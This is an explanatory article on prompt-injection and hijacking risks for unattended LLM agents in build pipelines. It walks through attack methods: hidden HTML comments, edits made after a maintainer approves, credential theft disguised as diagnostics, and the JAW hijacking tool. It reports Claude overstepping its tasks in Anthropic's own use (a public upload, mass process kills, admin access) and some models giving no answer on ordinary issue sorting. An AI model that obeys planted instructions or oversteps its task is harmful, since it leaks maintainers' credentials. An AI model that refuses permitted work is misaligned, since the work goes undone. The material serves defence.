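# Security of LLM applications that run headless or unattended

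## What changes when no one is watching an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows from it. In the first widely used LLM applications, a person typed in a chat window, the model answered, and nothing more happened until the person typed again. Newer applications also give the model tools to search files, run commands, edit code or send messages, and it sometimes uses them dozens of times for a single request. Many of these applications have no chat window. They run inside build systems, on servers and from scripts, start when an email arrives or a timer fires, and hold stored keys to real systems.

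In a chat, the user does a fair amount of security work, mostly without thinking of it as security. When an application runs unattended, software has to do that work or it doesn't get done.

### Headless and unattended

Headless software runs without a graphical interface. An LLM application in headless mode usually receives its whole task at the start and prints a result at the end, with no way to ask the user a question in between. Unattended software runs with no one watching its steps or available to approve them as they happen. Software can be headless without being unattended, and vice versa. For example, a terminal tool has no graphical interface, but a developer can read each line as it appears and press a key to halt the tool. A graphical desktop agent can work all night with no one present.

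Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, also has separate settings for headless and unattended runs. In 2025 Anthropic described headless mode as a way to run the tool from scripts "without any interactive UI". The current documentation calls this non-interactive mode and adds a separate switch for runs in which nobody is available to answer permission questions. The switch is useful because a headless run can belong to a larger program that passes these questions on, perhaps to a person at another screen, and the run then waits for the answer. With the switch on, Claude Code doesn't wait and refuses any action that would have needed an answer.

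### The agent loop and where it runs

An agent is an LLM that works in a loop. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a text from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model reads this text and returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "read this file". If it returns a tool call, the harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns an answer. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an engineer's guide, compares the process to a growing document that accumulates the user's words, the model's words and the contents of every file or web page the agent has opened.

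Anthropic describes Claude Code as "the harness" and Claude as "the model inside it." NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. The division matters for security because the model only produces text, while the harness opens files, posts comments and decides whether to ask a person first. Two applications can therefore use the same model and carry very different risks.

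Agents of this kind run with no user watching in three main settings. One is the CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that tests, builds and releases software when code or comments arrive. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers describe each pipeline in a workflow file. An event such as a new bug report triggers the job, which runs on a machine called a runner that is often temporary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all supply ready-made components that add their agents to such workflows. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on these pipelines, reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that name the Claude Code Action, 2,200 that name OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that name Google's Gemini CLI Action. These counts don't measure how often the workflows run, and some of the files may be inactive or accept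 triggers only from a project's own members. Still, they show that the practice is well past the experimental stage.

Other agents run on servers inside a company's own product and start on a web request, an incoming email or a schedule. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a kit that embeds the loop from Claude Code in other applications and lets their developers set tools, permissions and cost limits in code. Developers call console tools from a terminal or script on their work machines, for instance to explain a failed build or check a change for typing errors. These tools can often reach whatever files and logins the developer has on that machine.

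OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes a single harness that runs the agent loop in all the company's Codex products, from the command line to the cloud. A team that moves an agent from a developer's screen into a pipeline may therefore keep the same model and loop, but it changes who supplies the text and who sees the result.

### Prompt injection

The user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a stranger's web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the small units into which models divide text. The model has no reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model follows as an instruction even though it came from an untrusted source. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack in which text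 from a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its vendor's rules. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, when their own data is at risk.

An attacker can type hostile text into the application's own input (direct prompt injection) or plant it in something the application will read later, such as a web page, an email or a bug report (indirect prompt injection). NIST calls it agent hijacking when planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear in pipelines, because a workflow may paste a stranger's bug report straight into the prompt, where a chat user's own words would go.

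Harnesses can wrap outside text in a notice that the text is for information only. *Agentic AI and Security* warns that the notice is not guaranteed to work, because the same model can respond differently to the same text at different times.

Estimates of how often injection succeeds against current models are disputed and have changed quickly. In 2025 Willison wrote that a plainly worded hostile instruction on a web page had a very good chance of working. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 indirect injection scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with an automated check on their actions, and the average success rate was 0.09% with permission checks bypassed. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 5.83%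 of the time with OpenAI's automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

The numbers for the Claude models are low, but they come from a fixed set of attacks that the testers had tuned against an older Claude model, not the ones they measured. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) asked for independent confirmation and described a case that he thought no such check would catch, in which a software package's ordinary-looking setup instructions tell the agent to fetch a second, malicious package. A workflow file can also keep specifying an older or cheaper model until someone edits it, so the newest models' test results are weak evidence of how well agents already installed resist attacks.

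### The lethal trifecta

A successful injection does limited damage if the agent has no private data and no way to communicate externally. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination that lets an injection steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by fetching the private data and sending it out. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

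Simon Willison's example of the "lethal trifecta" is a connector that GitHub offered for agents. This single tool had all three parts, since it could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, read private code, and publish proposed changes to a project. The ways data can leave are especially hard to list in full, because a web request, a public comment or even an image URL can contain stolen text.

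GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* modifies Willison's test by replacing its last element, a way to send data out, with "autonomous action without approval". This widens the test, since an agent that deletes records or floods a project with comments does harm without stealing anything. It also means that a user's approval removes one of the required elements, whereas under Willison's test an agent can be equally exposed with or without a user present.

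GitLab rates its unattended agents as less dangerous than its chat agents. It lists human approval as "not applied" for agents that run in its pipelines, but gives them an isolated machine, limits on network access and a restricted scope, and judges that these together break the trifecta. Its chat agents have no such sandbox and rely mainly on the user's approval. Machine-enforced limits can protect better than an inattentive user, but this is a vendor's rating of its own design, and the same documentation includes an attack sequence in which a pipeline agent reads an access token on the runner and posts it in a review comment. Blocking all other network access does not prevent this, because a review agent has to be able to post comments.

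### What a person in a chat contributes

A chat user supplies the input. Even when the agent reads other material, the user has chosen the task and when to run it, and usually has some idea of what the agent will open. The user also sees each reply before acting on it, and almost anyone would find it odd if a summary of a bug report suddenly discussed access keys. An interactive harness can require the user to answer a permission prompt before the agent takes an action with consequences. The user can also stop the run. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the user as part of the loop and able to interrupt at any point.

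Anthropic's figures suggest that people reviewing permission prompts catch few dangerous commands. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study, and the vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

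Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers may also have been more careless than usual, because their own files were not at risk in the test environment. Still, there is little doubt that users tend to approve requests carelessly. Willison, who is sceptical of the company's wider claims, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. Users do look harder at some requests than others, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action.

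The experiment tested only one of the user's contributions. It did not test whether people choose safer inputs than a trigger does, notice a strange reply, or stop a run that has gone wrong. Not all interactive sessions are closely watched, either. According to the same Anthropic figures, a quarter of them start in a mode that skips permission checks, so even with a person nearby, many already resemble unattended sessions.

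### One bug report, handled twice

A small software project might receive bug reports from the public, which its maintainer wants sorted by topic and urgency. One report might contain an ordinary description of a crash, followed by instructions for any AI system that reads it to find the project's access keys and include them in its answer.

In the chat version, the maintainer asks an assistant with access to the bug tracker to sort the latest reports. The model reads the hostile paragraph along with the rest of the reports and may follow it. If it does, the assistant tries to open a credentials file, which has nothing to do with sorting bugs, and a permission prompt may appear. If the maintainer approves the prompt without reading it, the credentials appear in a reply on the maintainer's own screen, but the attacker still hasn't received anything. The maintainer can notice the leak, close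 the session and replace the credentials.

A user who is watching an LLM application cannot always stop an attack. *Agentic AI and Security* describes one in which a user was browsing support tickets through an LLM, and a ticket from a member of the public contained instructions to find login tokens and write them into a comment. Outsiders could see the comment, so the tokens were already exposed by the time the user could read the model's reply.

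In the pipeline version, the maintainer has installed a bot once, some months ago, and then turned to other work.

1. A stranger files the report, and the filing is the trigger. Nobody decides that a run should start, and the stranger picks the time.
2. The harness places the report in the prompt, next to instructions that the maintainer wrote at installation. Nobody has read the report first.
3. The model calls tools, and the harness compares each call with a tool allowlist, the list of tools and commands that the agent may use without asking. Nobody answers a permission prompt. The maintainer gave all the answers in advance, without knowing what the reports would contain.
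4. The bot publishes its label or comment. Nobody inspects the text before it goes out, and on a public project its first reader may be the stranger who filed the report.
5. The job ends and the platform discards the runner. Nobody was in a position to stop it, because nobody knew that it was running.

The third step can be less restricted than one would guess. Isbarov and colleagues tested a bug-sorting workflow that Anthropic publishes as an example, and found that it places no restriction on the agent's tools and can be triggered by people with no write access to the project. The three Claude models they ran in it did not carry out the hostile instructions they tried. In a chat, a person could also have helped stop the attack, but here that depended on the model's refusal. Refusal can't be relied on everywhere. They cite an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline in February 2026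 as a case where such an injection led to credential theft.

A project can restore some of the human checks. GitHub lets maintainers require approval before a workflow runs on an outside contribution, and Isbarov and colleagues note that withholding approval blocks every attack they studied, since the agent never starts. Once a maintainer approves, the project is fully exposed again, because approval neither removes malicious content from the contribution nor limits what the agent can do. Requiring approval also removes much of the benefit of having a bot. Other teams review the agent's work after it finishes. Anthropic describes one customer, the self-driving company Nuro, that leaves research agents running overnight and has its engineers review the finished code changes in the morning. This works for changes that take effect only after review, but a comment the agent posts overnight is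 public for hours before anyone checks it.

### Harm with and without an attacker

In the bug report example, an outsider steers the agent, but an agent can also exceed its task without reading any hostile text. NIST lists attacks through adversarial data separately from threats that arise from "the behavior of uncompromised models", and has a further category for models with deliberately planted backdoors. Willison also distinguishes accidental damage from prompt injection, and says that injection worries him more.

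Anthropic gives three examples of overreach from its internal use of Claude. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing units and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked all three. After the classifier blocked the public upload, Claude Code asked the user what to do next, which doesn't help in an unattended run because no one is there to answer.

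Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. The sample held only flagged sessions, so neither figure shows how common such actions are in everyday use. Users also chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one. The figures do show that serious unrequested actions get past people who are nominally approving each step.

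Harm caused by planted instructions and harm the model causes on its own can look the same from outside, because in both cases the model may use a valid credential and a permitted tool. To tell them apart, an investigator has to check what the model had read beforehand. Preventing strangers from triggering a run removes one source of hostile text, but it would not have stopped Claude from turning to a public website when the internal drive failed. Restricting credentials and network access to what the task needs limits the damage in both cases.

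## How outside text starts and steers an automated run

In the bug report example, a stranger's post both started the agent and supplied text that the agent might then follow. A project can block either the trigger or the text, but each gives different protection. Tracing the text from the form where the stranger types it to the command that runs on the project's machine helps show the difference.

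### From a form field to a tool call

On most public GitHub projects, anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an issue, propose a code change by opening a pull request, or comment on what others have opened. Each of these actions creates an event, and GitHub gives any workflow that the event starts a record of it, including the text the person typed.

Outsiders can fill in more of that record than one might expect. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists fields they can write to, including titles, comments, branch names, file names, commit messages, and the author name and email address on a commit. The paper also covers n8n, a platform that businesses use to connect forms, email, chat and databases. In n8n, outside text can arrive in a hidden form field, an email attachment or a Telegram message.

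A workflow file usually puts conditions on the events that start a run. It might require the commenter to be a member of the project, or only that the comment begin with the bot's name. A stranger can't become a member at will but can type the bot's name, so checking only the wording prevents accidental runs but not deliberate ones.

In an earlier version of Google's official component for running Gemini CLI, a workflow read the text of an issue or comment, checked that it began with the agent's name, and passed it to a second workflow. The second workflow inserted the text into a prompt template and added a warning that the input was untrusted. Gemini CLI combined the result with its own safety instructions and sent everything to the model. The model could reply with a call to a tool that runs commands on the runner, but the harness accepted only commands on a short allowlist.

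A hostile comment therefore had to meet the start condition, overcome the warning, avoid a refusal by the model and stay within the allowlist. Fendley and colleagues wrote one that did all four. It looked like a routine bug report, presented the credential theft as a diagnostic check and used only permitted commands. The allowlist didn't stop the theft because those commands could read credentials held by another process on the same machine, and the agent could post them in a public comment. Google acknowledged the flaw and fixed it.

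Text can also reach the model without passing through the template. Some agents use a tool to fetch issues and comments after the run has started, so the text arrives as a tool result. By then the workflow has already checked its start conditions, and it may never have applied them to the person who wrote the text.

### Who starts the run

In what Fendley and colleagues call direct triggering, an outsider starts the agent and supplies its input, for example by posting a comment or filling in a web form. The outsider chooses when the agent runs and can try again with different wording. In indirect triggering, only an authorised person can start the agent. A maintainer might read a stranger's pull request, decide it looks reasonable and ask the agent to review it.

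Indirect triggering may be less safe than it sounds. A maintainer with authority looks at the text first, but the agent may receive text that the maintainer doesn't see. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source, but most agents receive the source. An attacker can put instructions in an HTML comment, in a collapsed section or in characters with no visible width, and the maintainer sees only an ordinary bug report.

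An attacker can also change the text after the maintainer has read it. The attacker posts something harmless, waits for the maintainer to start the agent, and edits the comment or updates the pull request before the agent fetches it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it is much older than LLM agents. In May 2025 the security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan described one in GitHub's dependabot-core project, where maintainers started tests on pull requests they had approved. An attacker who made a change at the right moment could have planted a backdoor in software that GitHub's users rely on. adnanthekhan also reported a similar flaw in Google Cloud Build, which lets a maintainer's comment start the build of an outsider's pull request. Neither flaw depended on an LLM, but an agent that reads a discussion partway through its run may give the attacker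 more time to make the switch than a job that takes a copy at the start.

People can also miss instructions in plain view. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes a test with 500 README files, the documents that introduce a software project and explain how to install it. The researchers added malicious steps that resembled ordinary setup instructions. Fifteen people each reviewed three files, and none identified the malicious steps. Agents followed the directly worded steps about 84% of the time. The group of reviewers was small and its members were not maintainers deciding about their own projects, but the result gives little reason to rely on a quick read before starting an agent.

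Indirect triggering still makes an attack harder, because the attacker has to interest a maintainer and wait, and can't try many variations quickly without someone noticing. This limits how often a stranger's text reaches the agent, but doesn't make the agent harder to steer once it does.

### How JAW tests for hijacking

It is hard to tell from a workflow file whether an outsider can take over the agent, because the conditions, the template and the tool restrictions are often in different projects and programming languages. Fendley and colleagues built JAW, a tool that combines three analyses and then attempts the attack.

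JAW first establishes whether an outsider's action can reach the agent. It represents the workflow as a graph whose arrows each carry a condition, then traces every route from an event to an agent. For a route with conditions g₁ to gₙ, the agent starts only if

g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ

is true, where ∧ means "and" and each condition applies to the state that the earlier steps have left behind. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, then looks for a solution. It may choose the text of a comment freely, but it can't grant the attacker membership of the project or change its settings. Any solution it finds also describes the event that an attacker would have to create. If a route depends on code that JAW can't interpret, JAW labels it unknown and does not treat it as open.

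The next analysis traces how the input enters the prompt. JAW puts a unique marker in each field that an outsider controls, runs the workflow, and intercepts the request to the model. The markers show which fields reach the prompt, whether the workflow has shortened or altered them, and what text surrounds them. For example, a field might arrive intact but under a heading that warns the model not to trust it.

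JAW also has to find out what the agent can do, so it replaces the model's reply with its own tool calls and lets the harness handle them as usual. The results show which files, commands and network addresses the agent can access, regardless of what the model would have chosen. The list of tools offered to the model is a less reliable indication because the harness may refuse some calls.

Another model uses this information to write the hostile text, and JAW revises the text after each failure. Fendley and colleagues tested how much each analysis contributed on nine combinations of workflow component and model. The full version succeeded on all nine, after an average of 2.3 to 6 rounds. A version that had to infer the start condition failed on eight. This difficulty gives public projects little protection, because an attacker can usually read the workflow file.

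### What the 4,174 hijacks mean

Fendley and colleagues collected 112,568 workflows from GitHub projects active in the year to March 2026 and all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery. They report that JAW could hijack 4,174 of the workflows and eight of the templates. The affected workflows involve 15 widely used Actions (ready-made workflow components), including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. The most common result was credential theft. In n8n, chat messages led to unwanted database queries and commands on the server.

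The researchers copied each GitHub workflow into a private test project, planted invented secrets, and ran it on their own machines, so they did not attack anyone's live project. For n8n they used isolated copies with fake credentials. They counted a theft only if a planted secret appeared somewhere an outsider could see it, such as a comment, a commit or a web request. JAW decoded disguised output, sometimes with a script that a model had written, before comparing it with the secret, and only an exact match counted. For other goals, JAW checked for the effect itself, such as a change in a database.

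This is much stronger evidence than a scanner's warning that a workflow looks risky, but it doesn't mean that 4,174 projects were about to lose their credentials. The researchers chose the secrets and permissions in the copies, and a real project may give its agent fewer. JAW could also fail any number of times in private, while repeated failures on a real project would be publicly visible. Several of the published examples ran models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

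The total of 4,174 also overstates the number of separate mistakes, because many of the workflows share a component and a single fix can protect them all. These workflows make up 3.7% of everything collected. The share is presumably higher among workflows that run an agent, since the collection wasn't limited to those.

### What people post on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for real prompt injection attempts against coding agents. They collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub between June and September 2026, about 95 million. They added roughly 48 million issues, pull requests, comments and reviews from an archive that goes back to August 2025, and separately checked the README files of the two million most popular projects.

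The researchers searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but that an agent receives. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments. About 4.9 million items contained them, mostly notes to human editors, disabled text or markers left by other software. Models sorted these items in two rounds, leaving 13,141. Of those, 60% contained only wording that GitHub had copied from a project's own form. Counting them would have wrongly attributed that wording to whoever filled in the form. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

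| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an AI writes | 374 | 16% | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | A form tells agents to leave one part for a person |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A fake notice tells a bug-sorting agent to reveal credentials |

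The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Of the items reviewed by hand, the models had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. The other 11 attacks were among items the models had classed as merely steering what an AI writes. A project that relied on a similar classifier to block hostile posts would get many false alarms and still miss some attacks.

Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets. Eight tried to falsify an agent's verdict, for instance by making it declare that an issue had passed a check. Another 16 tried to make an agent do a side task. Eleven of those 16 came from one account, which filed the same bait issue in its own projects and told any agent that picked it up to promote the account before fixing the bug.

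Most of the attacks (24 of 43) addressed an agent that the project itself runs, including 17 aimed at agents that sort new issues. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker must have found in the workflow's definition. Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, out of 32 when the bait account is excluded.

The low overall rate is a poor guide to the risk for any one project. Google's Gemini CLI project received four of the attacks between March and August 2026, while most projects received none. When Nakibly and Babo checked again in November, the hidden text was still intact in 34 of the 43 attacks, sometimes in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue does not delete its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still find it.

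Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an exploit works, and several of the targets pay rewards for reported flaws. Nakibly and Babo still counted these as attacks because the same services can receive real secrets. They excluded harmless posts that were clearly labelled as tests.

The count is a lower bound. It leaves out visible instructions, and it doesn't cover commit messages, code or the instruction files that a harness loads as guidance from the project's owner. The sample includes few comments from after the early months, and the models that did the first sorting may have missed some attacks.

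The most common use in the table, hidden notes that a project's agents use to coordinate, may turn out to matter more than the attacks, because anyone who can comment can type the same note. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in ten projects that record an approval or a skipped check. A forged note might not have to persuade a model, because some of these notes go to ordinary scripts that act on a fixed format. Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a project's real notes, and they did not test whether the scripts check who wrote a note. The rate of such coordination among new issues and pull requests grew fivefold in four months, so there will be more of these notes to forge.

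Agents that read the web encounter planted instructions too. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which published separate findings, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments.

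### Hidden commands that need no model

Some hidden commands in GitHub issues don't involve AI. In October 2026 Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, reported a coordinated campaign against public GitHub projects. The attackers injected commands through issues, pull requests and comments, and tried to extract data from the projects' pipelines. Radware also reported evidence that some commands had run. It counted 83 posts aimed at 61 projects, according to the developer blog Rulestack (2026) in *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI in 61 repos*.

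Such attacks exploit an old flaw. Many workflows contain short scripts for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. A maintainer might write a script that prints the title of each new issue by inserting it directly into the code. GitHub fills in the title before the shell reads the script, so the shell treats a stranger's title as part of the maintainer's code and runs any command it contains.

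This resembles prompt injection, since in both cases a stranger's text ends up among the instructions. But unlike a model, a shell follows its rules every time, so an attack that works once will keep working. For the same reason, the maintainer can fix the flaw completely by passing the title to the script as a separate value that the shell treats as data, but a model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions.

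Nakibly and Babo removed 30 posts aimed at this older flaw from their count. Reports of "hidden commands" on GitHub can easily confuse the flaw with attacks on AI agents, which would make those attacks look more common than they are. The confusion would also suggest the wrong remedy, because a better model doesn't protect a workflow that pastes text into a script.

StepSecurity, a company that protects build pipelines, describes a bot called hackerbot-claw that used five techniques against GitHub workflows. The bot stole a token with write access from one of GitHub's most popular projects. It also tried to get an AI code reviewer to commit malicious code.

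### How well current models resist

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models acting as agents. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug or checking email, and let the participant write one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer.

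Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and some attack strategies worked across several companies' models.

Even at the lowest rate, 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and with direct triggering each attempt takes little more than a new post. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady pace throughout the competition, so the participants were not running out of ideas. However, the rates average over beginners and experts, and a determined expert might do better or worse against a particular workflow.

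Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks limited to one turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. A real attacker would usually have to discover such details first. That argument is weaker for public pipelines, where the workflow file often contains the prompt and the list of tools. Participants also had to hide the attack, which made their task harder than attacking many unattended agents, whose final answer may go into a log that nobody opens.

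The competition tested models from the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generations, most with extended reasoning switched off. More recently, Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 real attacks against five newer models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were imitations that recorded calls without running them. They also gave each model every item with the hidden text removed, to tell whether an action was a response to the attack or an ordinary part of the job.

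Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra never carried out an injected instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed eight of the 43 injected instructions, one only in part. Seven of those eight were aimed at agents that sort new issues. Luna followed half of the instructions to falsify a verdict but only four of the 19 to steal secrets. This may be because sorting agents normally add labels but don't print credentials.

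The test used whatever attacks people had posted, and many were crude. Each model also responded only once to each attack, so the test could not follow an attack through several steps. Zero successes in 43 tries would not be surprising even if the true success rate were a few percent. The test Anthropic commissioned included more attempts, but it also used a fixed set of attacks. JAW and the competition's participants could adjust the text after each failure, but neither of these tests allowed that.

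In some runs, the agent resisted the attack but didn't do its job either. Opus returned no answer at all in 22 of the 43 runs, and Sonnet in 16. In an unattended pipeline, the bug report then stays unsorted until someone notices. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible part of the post was enough to cause them.

Removing HTML comments before the agent read the items stopped all eight attacks that had worked on Luna. It would not stop visible instructions, and would also delete the notes that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author, so that a project removes hidden text from outsiders and keeps its own.

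For many projects, the choice of model matters more than how well the best one performs. An agent that sorts every new issue runs constantly, and Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice for such work, so the cheapest model is likely to read the most text from strangers.

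## Trust and permission questions that nobody is there to answer

Whoever sets up an unattended agent has to answer in advance the trust and permission questions that the harness would normally ask a user. When a developer first opens a folder in an interactive coding agent, the agent asks whether to trust the folder, because a project can contain settings, environment variables and instruction files that change what the agent does. As it works, the agent also asks for permission to take particular actions.

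If the author of a headless workflow doesn't settle these questions, the vendor's defaults do.

### Answering in advance

An agent can refuse every action it would otherwise ask about. It can usually still read the project and report on it, which is enough for a code review, but it can't fix a failing test if running the test needs approval. The job may also end normally with the work undone.

The opposite choice is to allow everything. Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Codex and Gemini CLI each have an option nicknamed "yolo". Anthropic's *permission modes* warns that bypass mode offers no protection against prompt injection and recommends it only in isolated environments such as containers. Developers must accept responsibility in a dialog when they first turn it on in a terminal, but non-interactive runs show no dialog. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions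 (2026)* reports that since a November update, a few more actions need approval even in this mode, and unattended runs block them.

A tool allowlist falls between these extremes. With nobody to ask, the harness refuses anything that isn't on the list. This suits a job that does the same thing every day, but it is easy to make the list too broad. A rule that permits any Python program permits almost anything, since the agent can write the program. Even a rule that permits only the project's own tests lets the agent run whatever code a contributor has added to them.

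An automatic classifier is a second model that reviews actions before the harness carries them out. It can judge actions that nobody thought to list, but it makes mistakes.

When a team combines these methods, the order in which the harness applies them matters. According to Anthropic, its kit for building agents first checks rules that forbid an action, then the permission mode, then the allowlist, and finally any approval function the developer has written. A rule against an action therefore holds even in bypass mode, but an allowlist has no effect there because the mode has already approved every other action.

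### What Claude Code and Codex do now

Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code starts a non-interactive run in Manual mode if nobody has chosen a mode. It then denies any action that needs approval, unless an allow rule or the developer's own program approves it. Earlier versions could start such a run in auto mode, where the classifier decides whether to allow an action, if the run didn't fetch Anthropic's feature flags. Turning off telemetry was enough to cause this, so a privacy setting could change how Claude Code handled permissions.

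A few questions have their own defaults, and not all of these are refusals. In auto mode, Claude Code asks an interactive user before it first reads a file outside the project folder. In a non-interactive run, it skips the question and reads the file, which could contain credentials. But if a command would delete something like the user's home directory, a terminal session in auto or bypass mode shows a prompt that counts down for two minutes and then refuses the command, so that the session can continue if the user has left.

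Claude Code doesn't ask about folder trust in a non-interactive run. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that such runs disable trust verification, and its current security page mentions the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. Yet a non-interactive run can load the same project context as an interactive one, including the instruction file and any extra tools the project configures, according to Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* in May 2026. A "bare" mode leaves these out. Anthropic recommended it for scripts and planned to make it the default, but at that point script authors had to turn it on themselves. However, a project's own settings file can't turn on auto mode or bypass mode.

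OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings for Codex. The sandbox mode limits what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask first. According to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*, whoever sets up an automated run should set both beforehand. OpenAI's *Command line options* recommends the approval policy "never" for such runs. Codex then doesn't ask for approval, but the sandbox still applies. For build pipelines, OpenAI suggested a combination that lets Codex only read files. An October 2025 copy of the manual, onlinetool.cc's *Non-interactive mode*, gives read-only access as the default. Codex's yolo option removes both the approvals and the sandbox.

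Codex applies a project's own configuration file only if the user has marked the project as trusted, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (2026). That rule concerns settings, and in the tests described below, Codex still loaded an instruction file from a stranger's branch.

### The Gemini CLI advisory

Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted every folder when it ran in headless mode. On 24 April, Google published a security advisory about this with a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. The score partly reflects that an attacker needed no privileges on the target and no action by a user, according to *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), the advisory's entry in OSV, a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. The advisory limits the impact to workflows that run Gemini CLI in headless mode. In an interactive session, Gemini CLI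 would first have asked the user whether to trust the folder.

Because of the automatic trust, Gemini CLI loaded settings and environment variables from the project folder without asking. Environment variables are named values that programs read when they start, and some affect which other programs run. If a workflow reviewed a stranger's pull request, the stranger could run code on the runner by including a settings folder with malicious values. As with the hidden shell commands on GitHub, the attacker didn't have to influence the model's output.

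The advisory also covers a flaw in yolo mode. A maintainer could combine yolo mode with an allowlist, expecting the agent to run only the listed commands, without asking. Gemini CLI ignored which specific commands were on the list, so a maintainer who allowed only a command that prints text had allowed any command. An attacker still needed a prompt injection that worked on the model. Google recommended a strict allowlist for workflows that sort public issues, so maintainers who followed its advice could have been affected.

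Claude Code's bypass mode ignores its allowlist too, but Anthropic documents this as normal behaviour. Anyone who wants to limit what Claude Code does in that mode has to forbid specific actions or isolate the machine.

Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. A headless run now needs explicit trust before it loads a folder's settings, as an interactive session does, and the allowlist now applies in yolo mode. The corresponding release of Google's component for GitHub workflows is 0.1.22. That component normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI, but a workflow that specifies an older version remains vulnerable until someone edits it.

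After the fix, somebody has to decide whether to trust the folder, but the decision is still crude. Maintainers set GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE to true whether their workflow handles only trusted contributions or strangers' contributions too, though in the second case they should first follow Google's guidance on hardening the workflow. The variable covers the whole folder, so maintainers can't use it to trust the owner's files without also trusting the contributor's.

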